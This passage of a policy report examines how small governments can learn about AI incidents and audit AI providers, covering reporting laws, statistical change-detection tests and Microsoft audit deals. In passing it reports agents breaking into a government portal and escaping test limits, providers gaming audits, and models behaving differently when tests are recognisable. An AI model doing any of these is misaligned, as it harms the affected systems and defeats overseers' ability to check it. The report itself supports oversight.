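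At that hearing, Kwon promised immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates, a review of agents' tests back to November 2025 and more monitoring while new models are in training (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

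These promises are voluntary, though more specific than anything in Australia's or Britain's memoranda. "Immediate" still has no defined starting point, so OpenAI could say it gave notice immediately after it finished establishing the facts.

Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be sincere, since a law would also bind less careful rivals and make clear whom to tell. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, was less impressed by the industry's calls for new rules. White reports her concern that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

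On 10 November the government announced plans for a law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, one of which suggests a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

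It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027, and much could change before then. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but its proposal covered misaligned behaviour, where an AI system does things its users did not intend, as well as hacking. A law limited to cybersecurity incidents would cover another Medicare breach but not a tutoring chatbot that gave pupils dangerous advice.

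Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reports that the planned rules would apply to frontier developers operating in Australia. Australia can expect companies to comply because they want customers, data centres and research labs there. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in the country "to maximise leverage". A state where OpenAI has no staff and few paying users could pass the same law, but it would have much more trouble collecting a fine.

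### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada also obtained promises from OpenAI in 2026, after an eighteen-year-old killed eight people on 10 February in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. Ten days after the shooting, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI had decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police only after the attack.

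The provincial government said that OpenAI's representatives met one of its officials the day after the shooting to discuss a possible Canadian office, and did not mention the account. The next day, the company asked the province for a contact at the federal police.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that he was disappointed to have heard no substantial new measures. Two days later, OpenAI wrote to him and committed to referring accounts to the police under more flexible criteria, setting up a direct contact with Canadian police and improving its detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done. OpenAI said it would have reported the attacker's first account under the new criteria. Altman apologised to the town in April.

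Canada therefore got a named contact and a lower threshold 16 days after the shooting, without a contract or new statute. Australia got its undertakings 12 days after Albanese made the breach public. In both countries, a minister with national attention obtained commitments that no published memorandum contains.

But Canada asked for a different kind of report from the one a government needed in the Medicare case, which was about a model's actions. The police in Tumbler Ridge needed to know what a person might do. OpenAI's new contact passes on the names of dangerous users, but a ministry would not learn from it how often ChatGPT responds badly to a teenager who describes violence.

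A lower threshold also has a drawback that Australia's demands do not. Few people would object if OpenAI told a government about every server its agents broke into, but if it told the police about every user who wrote about violence, it would report novelists, frightened teenagers and people seeking help. Some of them live under governments that would misuse the information. A small state that wants Canada's arrangement should first decide who will receive the referrals and what they may do with them.

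### Other incidents, and how far the two cases generalise

OpenAI has also published accounts of incidents elsewhere. Some happened in security tests run by outside organizations, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular. In those incidents, models with reduced safeguards reached the public internet and acted beyond the test's intended limits. OpenAI says the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October.

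Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. One incident can affect several organisations, so comparing the number of organisations notified with the number of published incidents doesn't show how many remain unpublished.

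Publication is useful to a small state because the state can read the account without having a contract with the provider. A technical account of how an agent got into one server can also help others protect theirs. But the provider decides when to publish and whether to name the victim. If the victim isn't named, a health ministry could read the account without learning that the server was its own.

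The Australian case shows that a provider can know about a break-in at a government agency for weeks without telling the agency, even in a rich democracy with an AI safety institute. It does not show how long governments usually wait to be told. OpenAI may have warned some of the other organisations within days. Prompt warnings that cause no scandal leave little public record, and incidents that providers never find are missing from it entirely.

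The two cases also do not show that a small state would have waited longer, since OpenAI did not use its political contacts in Australia either. The difference would probably come after the government had been told. Altman took Albanese's complaint in person, and a senior executive flew to Sydney to apologise, although Altman declined to attend the hearing. Slovakia or Rwanda might have received the same email in September but had much less success in getting senior executives to respond in October.

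### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents, or soon will. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who is admitted to a school or receives a public benefit. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

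| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Regulator of the member state where it happened |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national regulators |
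| EU code of practice | As for Article 55 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
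| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Every fixed deadline in the table is shorter than the 29 days that OpenAI kept quiet. The laws are weaker on which incidents must be reported. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied program files from a statistics portal probably meets neither test.

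The European rules fit the Medicare case better, but it is unclear whether they apply. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to describe this case. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as harm to health, property or fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Medicare breach had few of these. The agent was also internal, and EU law covers unreleased models only in some circumstances.

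Article 73 would be even less likely to cover a tutoring chatbot's dangerous dieting advice. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, although one that assesses pupils to steer their learning may be. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. If the advice put a pupil in hospital, OpenAI might have to report serious harm to health under Article 55 once it had established a likely link to its model, but neither article would require a report if the pupil read the advice and ignored it.

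### What a small foreign government would receive

EU membership gives a small state an advantage. If a high-risk system seriously harmed someone in Tallinn, Estonia's regulator would be entitled to a report once the rules applied, whatever the education ministry's contract said. Reports about general-purpose models go first to the AI Office in Brussels, and to Estonia's regulator only "as appropriate". In either case, the regulator that receives the report may not be free to show it to the ministry.

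A country outside the EU would probably receive nothing under these laws. California's emergency office may share reports with the state's legislature and governor, other state agencies and the US federal government. The law does not name foreign governments as recipients, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with identifying details removed. A Rwandan official might read there that an AI agent had entered a foreign health system, but not learn that the system was Rwanda's.

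California's 24-hour rule may be an exception. The developer must tell an authority appropriate to the incident, which can include a police force with jurisdiction. If a model put lives at immediate risk in Kigali, Rwanda's police would seem the obvious choice. But the rule also refers to what the law otherwise requires, and nobody has publicly tested whether it obliges a company to call a foreign police force.

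Governments could pass reports to one another, much as medicines regulators pool reports of side effects, but none of these laws requires it. Australia's planned law would not require it either. If OpenAI reported that an agent had broken into servers in both Canberra and Wellington, the announced plans would entitle Australia to the report, but New Zealand would depend on Australia or OpenAI to pass it on.

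## What a buyer can measure without the provider's help

A government that relies on warnings from a provider may wait for months, but any customer with an API account can query a model as often as its budget allows. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside evaluators currently have no deeper access than this. A ministry can ask the model a fixed set of questions on a schedule, compare the spread of its answers on two dates, or track the probabilities it assigns to words. The fixed questions show whether the answers have become worse. The other two methods cost far less and can run every day, but they show only that something has changed.

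### A fixed national test set

The standard contracts allow ordinary questions, so the ministry's experts write a set whose right answers they know, such as doses from the national drug formulary. They fix the wording, the model's settings and the marking rules, then run the whole set when the ministry adopts a model, every month after that, and whenever the provider announces a replacement. The ministry stores every answer with the model's exact name, and a specialist reads the answers that have changed.

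An early experiment shows why the answers matter as much as the scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Most of the fall in GPT-4's score on identifying prime numbers came from the way it handled one instruction. The prompt asked it to reason step by step. The March version did, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version usually just replied "No", so its answers averaged fewer than four. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "No" scores 50%. Without the instruction to reason, even the March version scored only 59.6%. A ministry that had kept only the scores would not have known where to look for a remedy. OpenAI offered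 the two versions under separate dates, but an unannounced change could have done the same damage.

### How many questions are enough

Scores move up and down by chance, so a small set cannot distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose the nurses' assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and the health ministry wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The standard formula for the number of questions per model version is:

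n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.90 and 0.85, and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The numerator is about 1.71 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the ministry needs about 690 questions for each version.

Detecting a smaller change takes far more questions, because the formula for the number of questions divides by the square of the difference. Repeated testing also requires more questions. A ministry that runs twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one. It can keep the yearly risk to 5% by dividing that 5% among the twelve tests, but each test then needs more questions to detect the same change.

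| Fall in accuracy | Questions per version, one comparison | Cost per run | Questions per version, twelve comparisons a year | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | $2.40 | 350 | $4.20 |
| 90% to 85% | 690 | $8.30 | 1,200 | $14.40 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,840 | $46 | 6,720 | $81 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,750 | $177 | 25,820 | $310 |

The table gives costs for Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these prices on 18 September. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill, and the table assumes 500 in each question and 500 in each answer. If the model produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per question, 690 questions would cost about $43. The shorter version of the test would cost 21 cents on OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna.

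The main expense is staff time. A clinician who spends two minutes marking each of 690 free-text answers needs 23 hours per run. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but multiple-choice questions are less like the ones nurses actually ask. A second model could mark the free-text answers, but the ministry would have to keep that model's version fixed too, or a change in the marker might look like a change in the assistant.

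The formula assumes that each version answers a different set of questions. If both answer the same set, the ministry can focus on the questions that only one version got right, and may need fewer questions overall. For example, if only the old version is right on 7% of the questions and only the new version is right on 2%, about 280 questions are enough. The questions must differ in substance, because ten rewordings of one question provide little more information than the original.

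A dangerous decline on one topic can also barely change the average score. If 70 of the 690 questions concern babies with fever and accuracy on those falls from 90% to 60%, the overall score drops by only three points. The ministry would probably miss that drop, but it would very likely notice the decline if it scored the fever questions separately, since a fall that large takes only about 32 questions per version to detect.

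### Comparing the spread of answers

A language model's output is partly random, so asking it the same question fifty times produces a range of answers. If that range later shifts, something behind the API has probably changed. A ministry can detect the shift without knowing the correct answer to the question.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this idea into a formal test. The tester sends about 25 prompts, roughly ten times each, to a trusted copy of the model and to the API being tested. A program compares the answers in pairs and counts how many positions in the text match. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ. The program then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

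In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a version of Meta's Llama sold by one company, and found that 11 differed from the model Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The researchers could compare the endpoints with Meta's published model. A buyer of GPT or Claude has no published copy and must instead compare new answers with ones it collected earlier from the same API. The buyer can then detect changes since its first sample, but it cannot establish that the first sample came from the advertised model.

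A seller that wants to cheat can make detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish models from quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. Programs trained to recognise each model's style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy. Asking the model its name was little use, because a hidden instruction could often make it give a different one.

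Unintentional faults can be just as hard to find. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A test that is unreliable when a fifth of the answers are altered might have missed them.

Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao and colleagues ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they tend to pick. The buyer sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with a stored record of the real model's choices. The test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6-sol. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the stored record cost at most 96 cents.

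A ministry that buys through a reseller can test for a substituted model if it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found an unofficial reseller whose "GPT-5" differed statistically from OpenAI's. But a positive result does not prove that the seller substituted a model. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and only 8% of small changes in temperature, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model reasoned for more or less time. A ministry would still want to know about such a change, because less reasoning can mean worse advice.

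#### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely replies. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens are e^((z₁ − z₂)/T), where z₁ and z₂ are their scores and T is the temperature. If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If a small update then raises one score by 0.05, the odds at a temperature of 1 become 1.05 to 1, a change nobody would notice in a few answers. At a temperature of 0.01, they become about 148 to 1, so one of the two replies almost never appears.

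To use the method, a buyer sends a thousand or more very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps five whose replies differ. It records 50 replies to each as a baseline and collects three more to each at every later check. If the replies used to vary and are now almost always the same, the model has probably changed.

The researchers first tried this on small open models that they had altered slightly. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Theirs scored 0.90, and a year of hourly checks would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest older method that needed only text scored 0.88 and would cost $67. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

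The method does not work on every endpoint. The team found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched, and it could not use two others on Amazon Bedrock because they hid the start of the model's reasoning. The method also depends on a temperature setting, which Anthropic has removed from its newest API version.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The probabilities are more informative than the text because they can change even when the chosen token stays the same.

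Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor them with a prompt that consists only of the letter "x". The buyer asks for one token in reply and records the logarithms of the listed probabilities. It does this ten or more times, averages the figures for each token, and repeats the procedure later. The size of the change is the average gap between the old and new figures:

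S = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and k is the number of tokens. The figures fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, because of how servers group requests. The buyer therefore shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times, recalculating S each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an S at least as large as the original, the buyer concludes that something has changed.

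A year of hourly checks with this method would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The method was also the most sensitive of the three, and could detect when a developer had trained a model on a single extra example.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None occurred on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, which is good evidence that OpenAI kept those versions stable. Two occurred on Microsoft Azure's four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o, so a ministry that buys an OpenAI model through a cloud company should test the cloud version separately.

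The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier suspected changes, but none gave an explanation. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A small ministry might get no explanation either, but by detecting a change it would at least know when to rerun its test set.

Many buyers cannot use this method, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned up to 20 probabilities per token and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also make the check more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

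### Tests that a provider or a model can recognise

A provider could cheat on an audit by matching incoming questions against known benchmarks, then sending the matches to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues treat this as a practical attack. A national test set that never changes would be easy to recognize. A ministry should keep its questions private, send them from the account its clinics use, and replace some each year while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

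None of these studies caught a frontier model provider doing this. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider that did so would risk its reputation, because customers could find inconsistencies. Undisclosed changes at hosting companies are much better documented.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt resembles a test, even if its provider does not intend to deceive anyone. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. It proves that no tester who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk if the condition is expected to occur only a few times in the test. If one question in 10,000 would trigger the bad behaviour, a test of 690 questions has about a 7% chance of including at least one.

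A test can miss a rare failure even if no hidden condition triggers it. Suppose the education ministry holds 690 test conversations with its tutor and finds no dangerous dieting advice. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43%, which is more than 400 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations.

### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues more broadly against relying on outputs. Black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. They also evaluate the model together with the software around it. If the tutor declines to discuss extreme dieting, the ministry cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. If it was a filter, the provider could later remove it, and the earlier result would no longer hold.

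Auditors with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error as a black-box tester must. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability.

Auditors with white-box access can also look for evidence that a model lacks the information it would need to misbehave. The paper's example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal numbers distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model is unlikely to tailor its answers in this way.

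Auditors can also use training data and the developer's own test results to trace a fault to its cause and to design tests that the developer did not run.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It points out that black-box tests work on any model, however it is built, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is consistent with the case against relying on outputs alone, since the minimum may not be enough.

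A more recent reply, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), measures what deeper access adds by varying an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power in three tasks. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries helped much more than access to the model's internals. A ministry that wants to know whether its tutor gives shorter answers to girls than to boys should therefore probably focus on asking it more questions.

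By contrast, when a dishonest developer returned the model's response to some other input, an auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The first two tasks used small classifiers, not language models, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the results suggest that a ministry cannot make up for a provider's dishonesty just by making more queries.

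For the third task, the researchers trained detectors to spot lies told by four language models. Detectors that saw no internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors that saw one internal layer scored 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. However, detectors with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. White-box access clearly helps, but it does not yet give an auditor a reliable lie detector.

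Some of what a government wants to know never appears in a model's outputs. No number of questions to a public API would have revealed that an unreleased OpenAI agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, or which data a company used in training. Outsiders may struggle to learn such things even when a company gives them access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days on it at OpenAI's offices, where they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

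### Small languages

A small government may know more than the provider about how well a model works in the country's language. Estonian teachers know the words pupils use to talk about food and weight, and Estonian doctors know which drugs local pharmacies stock.

The Estonian Language Institute's new comparison of models is an example of a country using this advantage. Questions written by Estonians can test whether a model understands a pupil's slang or gives advice that fits the Estonian school system. A translated English benchmark would be easier to produce, but it would mostly test whether the model knows American facts in Estonian.

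A health ministry can learn more by asking some questions in both English and Estonian. If a model gets 92% of medical questions right in English and 84% in Estonian, it has most of the medical knowledge but handles Estonian less well. The ministry could then try instructing it to reason in English and answer in Estonian. If both scores are low, switching languages will not help, and the ministry should consider another model or give this one access to national guidelines.

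The cheap change detectors cannot replace this work. Miao and colleagues used prompts in Chinese and English, while Gao and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. Such prompts may well reveal that a provider has updated its model, but not whether the update made the model worse at Estonian.

Publishing the questions would help other researchers and might encourage providers to improve. It would also let developers train on them, so a higher score might then reflect memorised answers. The institute could publish half and keep the rest for its own tests.

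### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a government can inspect them and use any white-box technique without the developer's permission. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's nemotron-3-ultra have published weights, and Miao and colleagues ran both models on their own servers.

A ministry that downloads a model and runs it itself can also keep complete logs and decide when the model changes. For example, a health ministry could still run July's model to compare its answers about feverish babies with September's. Incident reports are harder to replace, because a developer that discovers a fault may not know who has downloaded the model. The training data may also remain secret.

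A ministry that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up much of this control. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes by tracking probabilities, 34 of which affected open-weight models. The ministry can still compare the rented model with its own copy, but it can't expect identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services with random word choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead uses the local copy to calculate how likely the advertised model was to produce each answer, and allows for the settings that an honest company might choose.

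Customers could get stronger proof from some recent processors, which can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights they used. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. The same hardware could in principle verify a closed model, but only if the provider chose to offer this.

Running a large open-weight model well takes expensive processors and staff that a small ministry may not have. Such a model may also answer less accurately in the national language, though the ministry can train it further on local texts. The ministry can run its national test set on both open-weight and closed models to measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an open-weight model, which it can inspect. Even if it stays with a closed model, the result would show whether it has a realistic alternative.

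## Audit rights won from cloud companies

Tests from outside cannot show what goes on inside a provider. Customers of cloud companies had the same problem in the 2010s, when they moved their files and email to computers they could not inspect. Some have since won the right to send in auditors. The Dutch government won it by negotiating for all its departments at once. The European Commission got better terms after a regulator ordered it to bring its use of Microsoft's software into compliance. European banks have audit clauses because the law requires them.

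### The Dutch government and Microsoft

A November 2018 report for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security found that Microsoft's Office programs collected personal data on a large scale without properly informing users, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor opens an investigation into Microsoft software*. The report was a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires before some uses of personal data. Much of the concern was about diagnostic data, which record how someone uses a program rather than what they write in it.

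By early May 2019, SLM Rijk, the ministry's office for dealing with large software suppliers, had negotiated new terms with Microsoft covering 300,000 workplaces in the ministries, the tax authority, the police and the courts. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), Microsoft agreed to process the data for three purposes instead of eight, and not to use them for profiling, market research or advertising unless the customer asked. The government also obtained "effective audit rights" and agreed to have an independent auditor check Microsoft's compliance every year. SLM Rijk was to publish a summary of the findings. In its memo in PONT Data&Privacy's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*, SLM Rijk describes all the agreements as binding, unlike the memoranda that Australia and Britain signed with AI providers.

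Some of the best evidence came from tests that didn't depend on Microsoft's records. Privacy Company, the consultancy behind the 2019 assessments, analysed the data that the programs sent over the internet. It found that the iPhone versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. It also compared two privacy settings, one of which was supposed to stop the installed software from sending diagnostic data, and saw little difference between them. Microsoft replied that it collected two other types of diagnostic data whatever the setting. These were black-box tests of a kind, and they gave the negotiators specific facts that Microsoft had to explain.

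The first deal did not yet cover Windows 10 or the mobile apps, and Microsoft had not made the same technical improvements to the browser version of Office. SLM Rijk advised government bodies to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version for the time being. This put pressure on Microsoft without a threat to drop all its products, which the company might not have believed. Microsoft later promised measures against six high risks in these versions, according to Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps*.

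The Dutch checked whether Microsoft kept its commitments. Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* reports that the consultancy had carried out repeat inspections since 2019. These tested the same commitments as the annual independent audits that the government had promised, though they may not have been those audits. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* records that the ministry published the Teams assessment in February 2022 with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The assessment found six low risks from diagnostic data and one high risk that depended on how organisations used the services.

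Small customers elsewhere benefited from the Dutch government's inspections without gaining the same right to inspect. Microsoft made its technical changes to the installed version of Office worldwide, so other governments got them without asking. The contractual terms at first applied only to the Dutch central government, and Privacy Company advised other organisations to negotiate similar ones, preferably through an umbrella body. In January 2020 Microsoft added a new data protection addendum to its standard terms, which stated more clearly what it could do with data but still relied on security auditors whom Microsoft chose and paid.

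SLM Rijk also looked for alternatives to Microsoft's office software. Its assessment of Google's G Suite, partly available on Issuu, describes the suite as a possible replacement if no high risks remained. SLM Rijk now manages government-wide agreements with Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon and European cloud companies, according to Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs*.

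The Dutch state still depended on Microsoft after negotiating good terms. In 2025 the tax authority decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud. The responsible minister, Eugène Heijnen, told parliament that a European provider or the state's own servers would cost more, take longer or lack necessary functions (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Even with a strong contract, a central office can't make every department do its own checks. The national audit office had found that two-thirds of the government's public cloud services lacked a proper risk assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*.

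### The same method applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that summarises documents, drafts text and takes part in meetings inside Microsoft's office programs. SLM Rijk assessed it much as it had assessed Office. SLM Rijk's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (18 December 2024) presents the results of a DPIA and a fundamental rights impact assessment, which considers a system's effects on people more broadly.

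The DPIA identified four high risks. SURF told school boards not to use Copilot for now, as PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported. SURF, SLM Rijk and Microsoft then held talks for nine months. On 11 September 2025 SURF lowered two of the four risks to medium, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks and gives the product an amber light.

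Another reassessment followed in May 2026. Michael Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's Dutch public-sector business, writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that all four of the original high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced" and that the advice to public bodies is unchanged. He has an interest in presenting this as approval, and the risks that were reduced may still be medium.

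The Copilot work shows that a buyer can use published findings to make a large company change an AI product, but it is less useful as a precedent for checking what a model tells people. A DPIA covers how personal data is handled. It can also address a false statement about a named pupil, because European law requires personal data to be accurate. Dangerous dieting advice contains no personal data, so an assessor could leave it out and still complete the DPIA properly. The fundamental rights assessment could cover such advice, but its method is less settled and it has fewer legal consequences for the supplier.

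Small buyers can reuse the Dutch reports, which is probably better than relying on Microsoft's own template. That template, *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), is for public-sector customers that want to assess Copilot themselves. It broadly follows a sample from Ireland's data protection authority and would save a small ministry a lot of writing. But the ministry would be starting from Microsoft's description of its own product, whereas Privacy Company looked for errors in that description.

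Any assessment of Copilot can also go out of date. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* describes "flex routing", which can send prompts to be processed outside the EU. An administrator can switch it off, but an organisation that leaves it on may need a new DPIA. A school that approved Copilot based on SURF's report therefore has to watch for new settings as well as new models.

### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

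The Dutch report of 2018 also prompted the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, to examine the institutions' contract with Microsoft, whose products more than 45,000 staff used. The EDPS found this contract much weaker than the Dutch agreement, which it called a "positive step forwards" in 2019, as Agence Europe's *EDPS has serious concerns over Microsoft software used by European institutions* reported.

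EDPS's *Outcome of own-initiative investigation into EU institutions' use of Microsoft products* (2020) describes a contract that Microsoft could largely rewrite by itself. The institutions had negotiated an umbrella agreement, but it incorporated Microsoft's standard terms, and Microsoft published a new version of one set every month. In January 2020 the company moved important data protection terms into a new document that the EU's contract did not mention, so it became unclear whether those terms still applied to the EU. If an institution objected to a new subcontractor, its only remedy was to cancel the affected service, or the whole suite if the service was part of one.

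The EDPS was just as critical of the audit clause, which repeated the wording of the law without explaining how an audit would work. Microsoft arranged yearly security audits, but a company can do well in a security audit and still use personal data unlawfully. The EDPS also held that an audit whose scope Microsoft chose could never replace the customer's own. It pointed out that Microsoft could refuse further audit requests and still keep its promise to "promptly respond" to them.

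This reasoning is directly relevant to OpenAI's right, where data protection law permits, to offer a summary of its auditors' reports instead of an inspection. The EDPS was interpreting a separate law for EU institutions, but that law's audit provision closely matches the GDPR's. An Estonian school could therefore argue that a summary may help it decide what to inspect but cannot replace the inspection.

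The EDPS recommended detailed audit rights and a duty on Microsoft to announce substantial changes that affected data protection. It accepted that a company with so many customers would want to avoid a separate audit for each, and thought one audit should be able to satisfy several customers.

The institutions signed a new contract with detailed audit provisions on 7 May 2021. Five days later the EDPS opened another investigation because it had indications that several of its main concerns remained. In its decision of 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) welcomed the audit provisions but found serious infringements. The contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect, for which purposes, or which data could go to which countries. Without those details, an audit right is of limited use, because an auditor who finds an unexpected transfer has no precise rule to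 compare it with.

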